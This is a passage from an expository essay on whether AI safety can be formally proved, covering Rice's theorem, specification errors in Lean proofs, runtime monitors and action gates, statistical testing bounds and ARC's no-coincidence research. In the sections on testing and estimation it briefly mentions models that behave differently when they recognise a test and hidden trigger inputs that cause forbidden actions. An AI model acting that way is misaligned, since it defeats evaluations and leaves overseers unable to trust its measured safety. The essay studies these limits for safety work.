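A computer can easily test whether a number is above 10. Pérez-Acle's forbidden operation is equally clear-cut, but Pérez-Acle acknowledges that it is "a specified event, not a model of harm." In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) argues from information theory that any specification of a concept like "harm" must be incomplete.

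An imperfect test is still useful if Bad covers every catastrophe along with some harmless states, because a proof that the system never reaches a Bad state then rules out catastrophes. For the reservoir, we could count every level above 8 as Bad in case the measurements are slightly off. This works when a system has only a few possible actions. It is much harder for an assistant that writes text and code for millions of people, because almost any output could contribute to some disaster. Nobody has written a test that covers every catastrophe such a system could cause and still lets it do useful work.

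### Does the model match the world?

The proof that the two-unit system never floods the reservoir assumes that at most 2 units of rain fall in a day. Suppose the level is 4 and a storm brings 3 units every day. The system releases 2, so the level rises by 1 each day, and the reservoir floods on the seventh day. The proof contains no mistake, but its assumption about rainfall is false in this case.

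Refuting the claim for the model also may not refute it for the real system. In the model, nine days in a row with 2 units of rain would flood the one-unit system, but the region may never have nine such days in a row, or the real reservoir may have an overflow channel that the model leaves out. The refutation is still helpful because it gives the engineers a specific sequence of events to investigate.

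We can avoid modelling the weather by making a claim about the machine alone, such as "whenever the sensor reads 5 or more, the system sends the command to open the gate". The claim covers every possible sequence of readings, so it needs no assumption about rain. But the reservoir can still flood if the sensor is broken or the gate is stuck.

The deployed system must also stay the same as the one in the proof. If a developer retrains a language model, the weights and the update rule change, so the old proof no longer applies. Even unchanged code depends on other software that the proof may not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. Its main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original.

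A Claude agent ran the program on more than 105 million test inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs that the theorem did not cover. One was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file with a stated data size of several exabytes could crash the program. The other was in the Lean runtime, the software that every Lean program runs on. When a program requested almost $2^{64}$ bytes of memory, an addition overflowed and the runtime reserved only about 23 bytes.

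### A checked proof of the wrong statement

Even if the model is accurate, the formula may not express what its author intended. Karazoupis demonstrated this with a faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean, posted on 4 December 2026. The intended claim is that every even number n from 6 up is the sum of two odd primes p and q. The faulty version requires only that p + q − n is 0. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers never goes below 0, so this holds whenever p + q is no larger than n, and p = q = 3 always works.

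The proof used real primes and ordinary arithmetic, with no extra axioms. All six kernel checks accepted it, correctly, since the statement as written is true. Karazoupis then used exact arithmetic to test the pair 3 and 3 on 999,998 even numbers, and it was wrong for all of them except 6.

The same slip could ruin a safety claim. Suppose an engineer formalises "the reservoir never floods" as "the spare capacity, 10 − level, is never below 0". Lean's subtraction for whole numbers never gives a negative result, so this statement is true of every system, including the one that floods on day 9, and a proof checker would accept a one-line proof of it.

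A fault in a checker can be easier to detect than a fault in the statement being proved. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bogus proof that exploited a bug in Lean. When the security firm had Lean list the axioms the proof used, the list included an extra one, which showed that the proof relied on Lean's compiler. In Karazoupis's example, the list of axioms would look normal, so a reader could find the problem only by reading the statement or trying it on a specific case.

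Mistakes of this kind apparently also happen by accident. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports two errors in the mathematical specification behind a verified implementation of ML-KEM, an encryption standard, and a third error in one of the correctness proofs. Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with Cryspen, the company that wrote the code, so this is one side's account.

A checked proof also doesn't show that the explanation that comes with it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem about a polynomial with a wrong proof, and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The model returned a correct proof that used a different factorisation. They also found that one estimate in OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations is stronger than the corresponding one in the Lean code. The Lean proof still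 establishes the main theorem, but it does not confirm every step of the written argument. Similarly, an engineer's explanation of why an AI system is safe could be wrong even if the formal claim has a valid proof.

People therefore still have to read the formal statement and all its definitions. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Louadi, 2026) measured how much reading this takes for ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, or 1/379 as much. But the statements used 218 definitions written specially for them, which only experts could check. Four weeks later, people still disputed whether one of the formal statements meant what OpenAI said it did.

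For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement came from a library that experts had already vetted. A safety claim about a language model would include billions of weights. People can check the statement without understanding the weights, because a program can confirm that they match those of the deployed system. The model of the environment and the test for Bad are much shorter, but no program can confirm that the environment model matches the world or that the test matches what people mean by "catastrophic".

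## Do these theorems rule out proofs that an AI system is safe?

These theorems do not rule out proofs that an AI system is safe. They show that no single method can correctly judge every program, and that in every consistent theory, some safe programs cannot be proved safe. But a developer needs a proof about only one system and can choose a design that makes the proof easier. Several papers draw stronger conclusions, usually by treating a limit on judging all programs as a limit on proving one system safe.

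### From all programs to one program

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends the halting problem to almost every question about what programs do. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on a program's behaviour, not on how its code is written. "Never opens the floodgate" is semantic, and "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. Rice's theorem is:

*If some programs have a semantic property and others don't, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.*

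"Never takes a harmful action" is such a property. Let H be a program that takes a harmful action. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M in isolation from the outside world and then runs H. The new program takes a harmful action exactly when M halts, because it reaches H only if M halts. A program that could always tell harmful programs from harmless ones would therefore solve the halting problem.

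In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used this construction to argue that it is impossible to contain a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. Their theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow for a particular system. A fixed program is either harmful or harmless, and we may be able to prove which.

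Their definition of containment is also very demanding. A control must stop the system whenever it would harm people and let it act in all other cases. A control that also blocks some harmless actions would not count, although it might be adequate.

A system can have provable limits even if it can run any program, the ability that leads Alfonseca and colleagues to dismiss formal verification of a superintelligence. One example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. If its language has no instruction for sending data over a network, and its own code never sends any, a short proof shows that no program it runs can do so. Nobody can decide in general whether those programs halt, but the proof doesn't depend on that.

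*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But a model could be unpredictable in many ways and still provably never do one particular thing. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes further and states that even if someone built a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. It quotes researchers who doubt that anyone can prove much about extremely complex systems, but their doubt is an intuition rather than a theorem.

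### Safe programs that a checker misses

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that approves or rejects programs written by an AI assistant. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for approvals and another for rejections, and a computer must be able to check the evidence for each verdict. For the rule "never perform the forbidden operation", the rejection rulebook can cover exactly the programs that break the rule, because a run that performs the operation is conclusive evidence, but no approval rulebook can cover exactly the programs that follow it. For "never reveal the secret" and "answer every request", neither rulebook can be exact.

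Any approval rulebook that never approves a harmful program must therefore fail to approve some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a safe program. It searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. If the evidence existed, the rulebook would have approved a harmful program. So no such evidence exists, and the program searches forever without doing harm. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the program was fewer than 950 characters longer than the rulebook's checker.

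We have just proved that this program is safe, assuming that the rulebook never approves a harmful program. The rulebook itself cannot use that assumption. A stronger rulebook could approve this program but would fail to approve another safe program. Pérez-Acle therefore does not claim that gatekeeping is hopeless.

A similar program appears in Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They prove that no AI system can have all three of the following properties:

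- **Accurate:** it never gives a false answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- **Trusted:** some people assume that it is accurate.
- **Human-level:** it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

An earlier version of the paper called the first property "safety" and the third "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). These names made the theorem sound like a limit on harmless AI, although a system that gives only correct answers could still help someone build a weapon.

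In the simplest version of the proof, the system A always gives some answer. Let G be a program that runs A on the question "Does G halt?" If A answers yes, G loops forever, and otherwise it halts. An accurate A cannot answer yes, because G would then loop forever. So G halts, and anyone who assumes A is accurate can prove this, although A cannot give that answer. A variant of G enters a harmful state if A answers that it is harmless. The variant is harmless, but an accurate A cannot certify it.

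People do better than A here only because they can assume that A is accurate. If A relied on the same assumption, it would answer yes, and G would then loop forever, making that answer wrong. A different AI system that trusted A could answer correctly. We could also build a version of G around a particular mathematician's answer, and that mathematician could not correctly answer yes.

The theorem does not rule out a proof that A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to be based on proof, testing or both. A system proven accurate still could not answer certain questions about itself, but it could solve a vast number of other problems.

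### Does complexity make compliance unprovable?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that no fixed verifier can certify all sufficiently complex examples of safe behaviour. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. In Hasan's model, x records one input to an AI system, its output and the policy that the output must satisfy. The theorem is that for any sound theory T and all sufficiently large n, T cannot prove any statement of this form:

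*x complies with the policy, and K(x) is greater than n.*

This follows from Chaitin's argument about coin tosses, which shows that T cannot prove even the second half of the statement for large n.

Hasan concludes that T cannot certify every complex record that complies. This doesn't follow, because the theorem covers only proofs that a record is both complex and compliant. Suppose the policy is that x must end in 0. Half of all strings of any given length comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant records are common. Yet we can prove that a record complies by looking at its last digit, however complex the rest is, and only the claim about its complexity is unprovable.

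The same is true of Hasan's more realistic policies, such as a minimum stopping distance for a vehicle. If a computer can calculate from the record whether the vehicle kept its distance, then Q proves of each compliant record that it complies. Compliance can be unprovable if the policy concerns something like whether a program ever halts, but this follows from the halting problem, not from the record's complexity. Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output, which would be impossible if compliance were unprovable.

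### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof about today's version of a system may not cover tomorrow's. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, treats self-modification as a computable rule that turns each version of a program into the next. The theorem makes three assumptions about this rule:

- Its effect depends only on what the program does, not on how its code is written.
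- It turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- A program that never answers anything counts as unsafe, and the rule does not make it safe.

Under these assumptions, no program can decide in every case whether an update preserves a program's status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

A small example refutes Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that a system can have a lasting safety certificate only once it has stopped changing what it does. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every question and never answers 5, and each update adds 1 to all of its answers. This update rule meets the assumptions, since it turns a program that always answers 4 into an unsafe one. If the first program always answers 6, later versions answer 7, 8, 9 and so on. The system never stops changing, and induction proves that every version is safe.

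A more useful system might adopt each new version only after checking a proof that it is safe, which Löb's theorem allows.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a program can pass any verifier that checks only its behaviour on finitely many inputs, and still misbehave on others. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone. Gumbau Mezquita extends the conclusion to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many inputs. But a proof checker doesn't have to run the program on every input. For example, the short proof about the two-unit reservoir system covers infinitely many sequences of rain.

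### Designing systems so that a proof exists

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that AI systems write programs together with proofs that the programs meet a specification chosen by people. A simple checker would test each proof, and powerful hardware would run only programs that have one. Finding the proofs might take a very capable AI system, but the checker can be small (one for Metamath has 300 lines of Python). The AI system that writes the proof does not have to be trustworthy, as long as people can trust the checker and the specification.

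Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this plan, because nobody has to judge arbitrary programs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of similar approaches that combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Developers of systems above some level of risk or capability would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence that those systems are safe.

Tegmark and Omohundro also overstate what follows when a safety property has no proof. They infer from Gödel's completeness theorem, and from the fact that real computers have finitely many states, that there must be a way to violate the property. This is correct for a fully specified finite machine, but the proof may be too long to write down, as with the gigabyte machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF. So the lack of a usable proof does not show that an attacker could find a flaw.

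For a machine with unlimited memory, the inference fails. The completeness theorem then guarantees only that the violation happens in some model of the axioms, where it may come after a nonstandard number of steps, which no real run reaches.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) suggests building AI systems from components already proven to have a given property. If every permitted way of combining the components preserves that property, the whole system has it too. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of steps, so a network with finitely many layers always halts.

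For such a network, a computer could in principle check every possible input. But 1,000-bit inputs already give about 10^301 cases, so Melo and colleagues propose a filter. A separate program, the judge, tests each output of the network. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a standard output that the judge accepts. The filtered system therefore always satisfies the judge, and proving this doesn't require understanding the network.

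The filter works only if there is always an acceptable output. In the reservoir example, suppose the level is 10, two units of rain fall and the system can release at most one. The reservoir floods whatever the system does, so a filter would have had to act earlier. Melo and colleagues also warn that an agent, which runs a model repeatedly in a loop, may never halt even if each run of the model does, so they recommend limiting the total number of steps. They acknowledge that writing the judge is the hardest part.

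Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite machines that halt lets us verify each fixed machine, but not decide which safety claims hold on every possible finite machine. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the first-order statements true in every finite structure. But particular claims about all finite machines can still have proofs, and a developer may need a proof only for the hardware in use.

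### What verified software has achieved

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced a computer-checked proof that its C code does what its specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language. The proof had about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years, compared with about two for designing and writing the kernel. The team also designed the kernel to make the proof easier, for example by letting it run with interrupts switched off most of the time.

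The proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. Further proofs show that seL4 prevents programs from changing memory without permission, whatever code the programs contain. If one of those programs were a language model, the proofs would guarantee limits on what it could do to the rest of the computer, but they would not cover what people do after reading its answers.

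In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that the seL4 proof had taken "gargantuan effort" and predicted that AI would soon make such proofs much easier to produce. That prediction has held up well, as lean-zip and the AI-assisted proofs about the record-breaking Turing machines for ZF show.

### Is the obstacle logic or the world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) accepts that formal verification works for software but argues that the most serious AI threats involve people, organisms and societies, which nobody can model precisely enough for a proof.

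One of Dickson's examples is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to check its software for bugs, but this did not guarantee a safe landing or rule out a faulty transistor. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

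DNA synthesis is a harder case. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines to refuse to operate without a proof of safety. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Even if someone had a proof about a synthesis machine, they would still have to confirm that the physical machine matched the one in the proof.

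Omohundro replied that most of Dickson's specific points were right, but drew a different conclusion. Engineers already build reliable things in a complicated world by designing them so that simplified models are good enough. Omohundro also aims to secure the infrastructure that an AI system could attack, with software that has no security holes and hardware that does not leak secret keys, which is a narrower goal than predicting everything an AI system might cause. Proofs about the hardware could also limit how much computing power AI systems can use.

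A reader commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* made a similar point about DNA. Proving that a machine cannot make certain listed pathogens does not require simulating the human body. A computer can check each requested sequence against the list, so the claim about the machine's software can be Pi-one. But the list would not include a pathogen that nobody has thought of, the case that worries Dickson most.

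Both sides are right about different claims. Proofs can establish that a lock's software opens it only for the correct key, or that a program never uses a permission it lacks. Nobody has a comparable proof that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone. Better theorem provers will not produce one, because it would require an accurate model of the reader, which nobody has. Dickson expects AI to help much less with such models than with proofs.

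### What does it cost to demand a proof?

A gatekeeper that refuses every program that lacks a safety proof will refuse some safe ones, but for some rules we lose almost nothing. One version of the Goldbach program opens a safe if it finds a counterexample. Proving that it never opens the safe would prove Goldbach's conjecture. But we can replace the instruction that opens the safe with one that stops the program. The new program can't open the safe, and if the conjecture is true, it behaves exactly like the old one.

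The same change works whenever the harm is a single operation that the computer can recognise before carrying it out. Every safe program then has an equivalent with an easy safety proof. The Linux kernel already applies a rule of this kind to small add-on programs, called eBPF programs, which it accepts only if its verifier can establish that they are safe. The verifier also rejects some safe programs, which developers usually rewrite until they pass.

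The number of safe programs a gatekeeper refuses depends heavily on its method. Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule that approves a machine only if its table doesn't contain the forbidden operation. The rule approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. In a separate test, more careful methods certified as safe 98.2% of all 483,641 programs with up to four instructions. Neither the machines nor the programs resemble useful software, so these figures are weak evidence of how many useful safe programs a proof requirement would exclude in practice.

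The loss could be much greater for a language model. We cannot remove its harmful outputs by deleting a single operation, and whether an answer does harm may depend on what the reader does next. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that neural networks appear too messy to verify easily. They expect AI to extract the methods that networks learn and rewrite them as ordinary code, without losing performance. No theorem rules this out, but nobody has done it for a leading language model.

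If proving a model's good behaviour turns out to be impossible for the most capable AI systems, a rule that demands such proof would exclude them all, including any that are in fact safe. Tegmark and Omohundro think preventing human extinction justifies even very large sacrifices. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* would limit the sacrifice by requiring guarantees only above certain thresholds of risk or capability. Developers could also prove claims only about the software around a model, such as the code that controls which files it can change. That would exclude far fewer systems but give no guarantee about the model's answers.

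## What can support a safety claim that has no proof?

Nobody can yet prove that a chatbot's answers will never do serious harm. Developers can still test the system, stop it when it is about to break a rule, prove a narrower claim about it, or study its internal structure to estimate how often it fails. These methods support different claims, most of them weaker than the claim that the system will never do serious harm.

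### Testing and the rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time we use it, independently of every other use. The probability that n tests in a row go well is then $(1-p)^n$. If this is below 5% for some p, a clean result rules out that p with 95% confidence. The borderline value satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

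After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or about one failure in 3,300 uses. This means that a system with a higher rate would pass all 10,000 tests less than 5% of the time, not that the true rate is below the bound with probability 95%. A system with a somewhat lower rate can easily pass. One that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 36.8% chance of a clean result, according to Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

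Kaur argues that tests work well for common failures. If a system fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time, 520 tests without a failure favour the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the rate is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000, the factor is only about 1.03.

The bound also applies per use, so at 0.03%, a million uses could include 300 failures. To keep the chance of even one catastrophe in a billion uses below 1%, the rate must be at most 1 in 10^11, and showing that takes about 300 billion clean tests. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the rule to AI agents that may act without approval once people have approved ten actions in a row. Ten clean trials leave open a failure rate of up to 26%. The trials also take place under review, but the operator needs to know how the agent behaves without review.

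Tests are often not independent. Developers may write a few templates and turn each into many similar prompts, so a system that handles one variant probably handles the rest. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1 between variants, 10,000 tests count as about 2,900 independent ones under Kaur's approximation, and the bound rises to about 0.1%.

### Inputs that the tests did not sample

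Suppose a system does something forbidden only when its input contains a certain 20-digit code. Ten thousand random codes would almost certainly miss it, and the rule of three would correctly put the failure rate below 0.03%. But an attacker who knows the code can cause a failure every time. The Pi-one claim "no input makes the system do this" is false because one such input exists, however rare it is.

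The same problem arises without an attacker if conditions change. Tests in English give no bound on failures in Turkish unless we have reason to think the system behaves alike in both. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a measure of similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 with each other but less than 0.06 with the real messages. The real messages were mostly ordinary, so the comparison does not show how closely the tests resemble real attacks.

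Testers can also search for failures instead of sampling inputs. Kaur imagines an expert campaign that would find a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and in 10% of acceptable ones. If such a campaign finds nothing, the evidence favours "acceptable" by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to favour a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by the same factor. But the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert makes a hundred attempts. Testers also have to measure the real percentages, for instance by trying the campaign on systems known to be unsafe. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it.

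### What a monitor can enforce

A violation of a Pi-one claim happens at a definite moment, so a monitor running alongside the system can watch for one and intervene, without having to predict whether it will ever happen. To enforce "never write to the part of the disk that starts the computer", the monitor checks each write and blocks the forbidden ones, even though no program can decide in advance which programs would attempt such a write.

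Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, asked which policies a monitor can enforce. They start from four conditions on the test that the monitor applies to the run so far:

- A program obeys the policy exactly when all its possible runs pass the test.
- If a run passes, so does every beginning of it.
- If a run fails, some finite beginning of it already fails.
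- A computer can carry out the test on any finite beginning.

They prove, as Mahesh Viswanathan had done in another model, that a policy has such a test exactly when "this program obeys the policy" is Pi-one. If a policy has such a test, a computer can search all finite beginnings of a program's runs and will find a failure if there is one. Conversely, suppose some search halts exactly when it is given a program that breaks the policy. A monitor can run one step of this search for each step of the program and raise the alarm if the search halts.

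That alarm may come long after the damage. So being Pi-one is necessary but not sufficient for a monitor to enforce a policy. The monitor must also observe an action before it takes effect and have a response that does not itself break the policy. For example, a monitor that can only shut programs down cannot enforce "this program never shuts down".

A monitor must also be able to recognise a moment when stopping the program still helps. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. Under the policy, a program must not use the resource after announcing that it has finished. A monitor can recognise every violation because it observes the announcement and then the use, but by then two programs may be using the resource at once. To prevent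 this, the monitor would have to block false announcements, and identifying those means solving the halting problem.

A policy can be Pi-one even if no monitor can enforce it in time. Hamlen and colleagues call a test "benevolent" if a computer can run it, it catches every bad beginning, perhaps early, and it never interferes with a program that obeys the policy.

Rewriting a program before it runs can sometimes enforce a policy that a monitor can't. Suppose a program must behave exactly as it would if a secret file did not exist. This policy is not Pi-one, so no monitor can enforce it. But a developer can rewrite the program so that any list of files it requests omits the secret one. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the developer doesn't need to identify them.

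Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the theory to AI agents that send emails or move money. A gate checks each action before it happens, because nobody can undo it afterwards. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce a policy without obstructing any agent that obeys it if and only if every violation becomes final at some definite moment and the gate can compute whether the actions so far are still acceptable. A daily limit on transfers meets both conditions, but a requirement that every payment eventually be followed by a confirmation does not. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may obstruct an agent that would have confirmed it. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce this policy.

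Ray's theorem assumes that the gate's checks are correct. A gate can reliably add up transfers, but deciding whether an email contains private information takes a judgement that can be wrong.

### Proving a narrower claim

Developers can tighten limits on how long a system runs, which inputs it accepts or what it can do until they can prove that it is safe within those limits.

A claim with a **time limit**, such as "The system does nothing forbidden in its first T steps", always has a proof or a refutation, though possibly a very long one. A computer can settle it by running the system for T steps in isolation. As with finite memory, no method that is always right can be much faster in every case. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers on programs written to contradict them, and only the one that used the full time limit was right.

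Most programs are easier to judge. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs and found that violations usually came early. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, while a 128-step test caught every unsafe program in the experiment, regardless of length.

A safety claim with a time limit of T steps does not cover anything that happens later, so the operator must stop the system at step T. If the system can save its work and restart, the claim covers only the first run.

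An assumption about the inputs can make a safety claim provable. The reservoir controller that releases one unit of water a day can let the reservoir flood after nine days of heavy rain. It is safe if we assume at most one unit of rain a day, because a day that starts with the level at 4 or less reaches at most 5, and the release brings 5 back down to 4. The proof does not cover a day with two units of rain.

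Software can enforce such a limit by refusing other inputs. Suppose an AI system accepts only a form with 20 yes-or-no questions, and its answer depends on nothing else. The form can be filled in 1,048,576 ways. Testing all of them proves the claim for every input, whereas testing a sample would only bound the failure rate. However, users can't tell the system anything beyond those 20 answers.

For some payment software, we can prove that an assistant can send at most 100 euros a day through it, whatever the language model writes. The limit also blocks larger payments that the user wants, and it doesn't stop the assistant from persuading the user to send money personally.

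Pérez-Acle's general point is that a gatekeeper needs a checkable list that contains every program it must accept and no unsafe ones, but it doesn't have to classify every program correctly. The list is trivial to check if the gatekeeper must accept only two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, but no such list exists if it must accept every safe program.

### Estimates that assume independence

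The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is trying to estimate how often a neural network fails by analysing its structure. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) sets out the basic rule, which is to treat two quantities as independent until there is a reason not to. The default estimate for the average of a product XY is then the average of X times the average of Y. The probability estimate for Goldbach's conjecture started from the same assumption.

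Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a small example in which a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold for one input in 10^18. Finding this rate by random testing would take about 10^18 tests, but about three million are enough to estimate the three separate rates. But if the conditions have a common cause and always occur together, the true rate is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

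ARC's hope that such errors can be found rests on the no-coincidence principle, the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 3s made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, we would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which compute an output of the same length as the input and never give two inputs the same output. Take circuits with 30-bit inputs, and call a circuit "special" if no input ending in ten 0s gives an output ending in ten 0s:

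1. About a million inputs ($2^{20}$) end in ten 0s.
2. If the circuit scrambles its inputs at random, each of their outputs ends in ten 0s with probability 1/1,024.
3. We therefore expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the probability of none is about $e^{-1024}$, less than 1 in 10^444.

A circuit that flips every bit is still special, because it turns the final 0s into 1s. The conjecture is that every special circuit, of any size, is special for a reason that can be given in a fairly short explanation. More exactly, it is that there is a fast checker that accepts at least one short explanation for each special circuit, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

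An accepted explanation is weaker than a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first ten bits alone and scrambles the other twenty. For inputs ending in ten 0s, only the middle ten bits affect how the output ends. Those bits have 1,024 settings, each with a 1/1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten 0s. On average one setting does so, but about 37% of these circuits have no such setting and are special by luck. ARC expects the checker to accept "the first ten bits stay the same" as an explanation for all of these circuits, including the 63% that are not special. If the checker had to reject every circuit that is not special, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would give every problem in NP short certificates for its "no" answers. ARC also thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, because nobody could rule out a circuit that is special for no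 reason.

### What ARC has shown, and the rare exception

The conjecture is still unproved. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, with an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. Most of the progress has been on a related goal, matching the accuracy of random testing in the same computing time without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred test inputs, such a method counts those hundred outputs but doesn't use them to estimate the rest. That matters if a system might behave well only during tests.

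In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* reported a method that beats random testing, in theory and in experiments, for simple neural networks with many units in each layer. It estimates a network's average output without running the network. But these networks are untrained, with random weights. While leading language models have billions of parameters, Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes matching random testing on a trained model with 432 parameters as a possible "major research breakthrough".

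An estimate can also be accurate on average and miss the one case that matters. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* compares the problem to a combination lock. If one of the million six-digit codes opens the lock, an estimator can put the chance that a random code works at zero, without doing any work or finding the code, and be off by only one in a million.

The no-coincidence principle also doesn't imply that every exception has a reason. In a discussion of the conjecture, Hilton points out that ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, and that if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen by luck. The principle covers only coincidences too unlikely to arise in this way, and a single catastrophic input among a vast number of harmless ones may not be that unlikely.

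To support "never", the estimated total number of bad inputs has to be far below one. A low failure rate can still leave many bad inputs. There are about 10^301 possible 1,000-bit inputs, so if one in 10^18 causes a catastrophe, about 10^283 inputs do, and an attacker needs only one. The estimate for Goldbach's conjecture is low enough, because the probabilities of a counterexample add up to almost zero over all the unchecked numbers.

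The Alignment Research Center (ARC) answers the combination lock by arguing that training must have put the lock into the network, so an explanation of the network's structure should reveal it. But someone could disguise the structure. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its behaviour. ARC's 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, therefore proposes watching the training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. Its author acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to do this.
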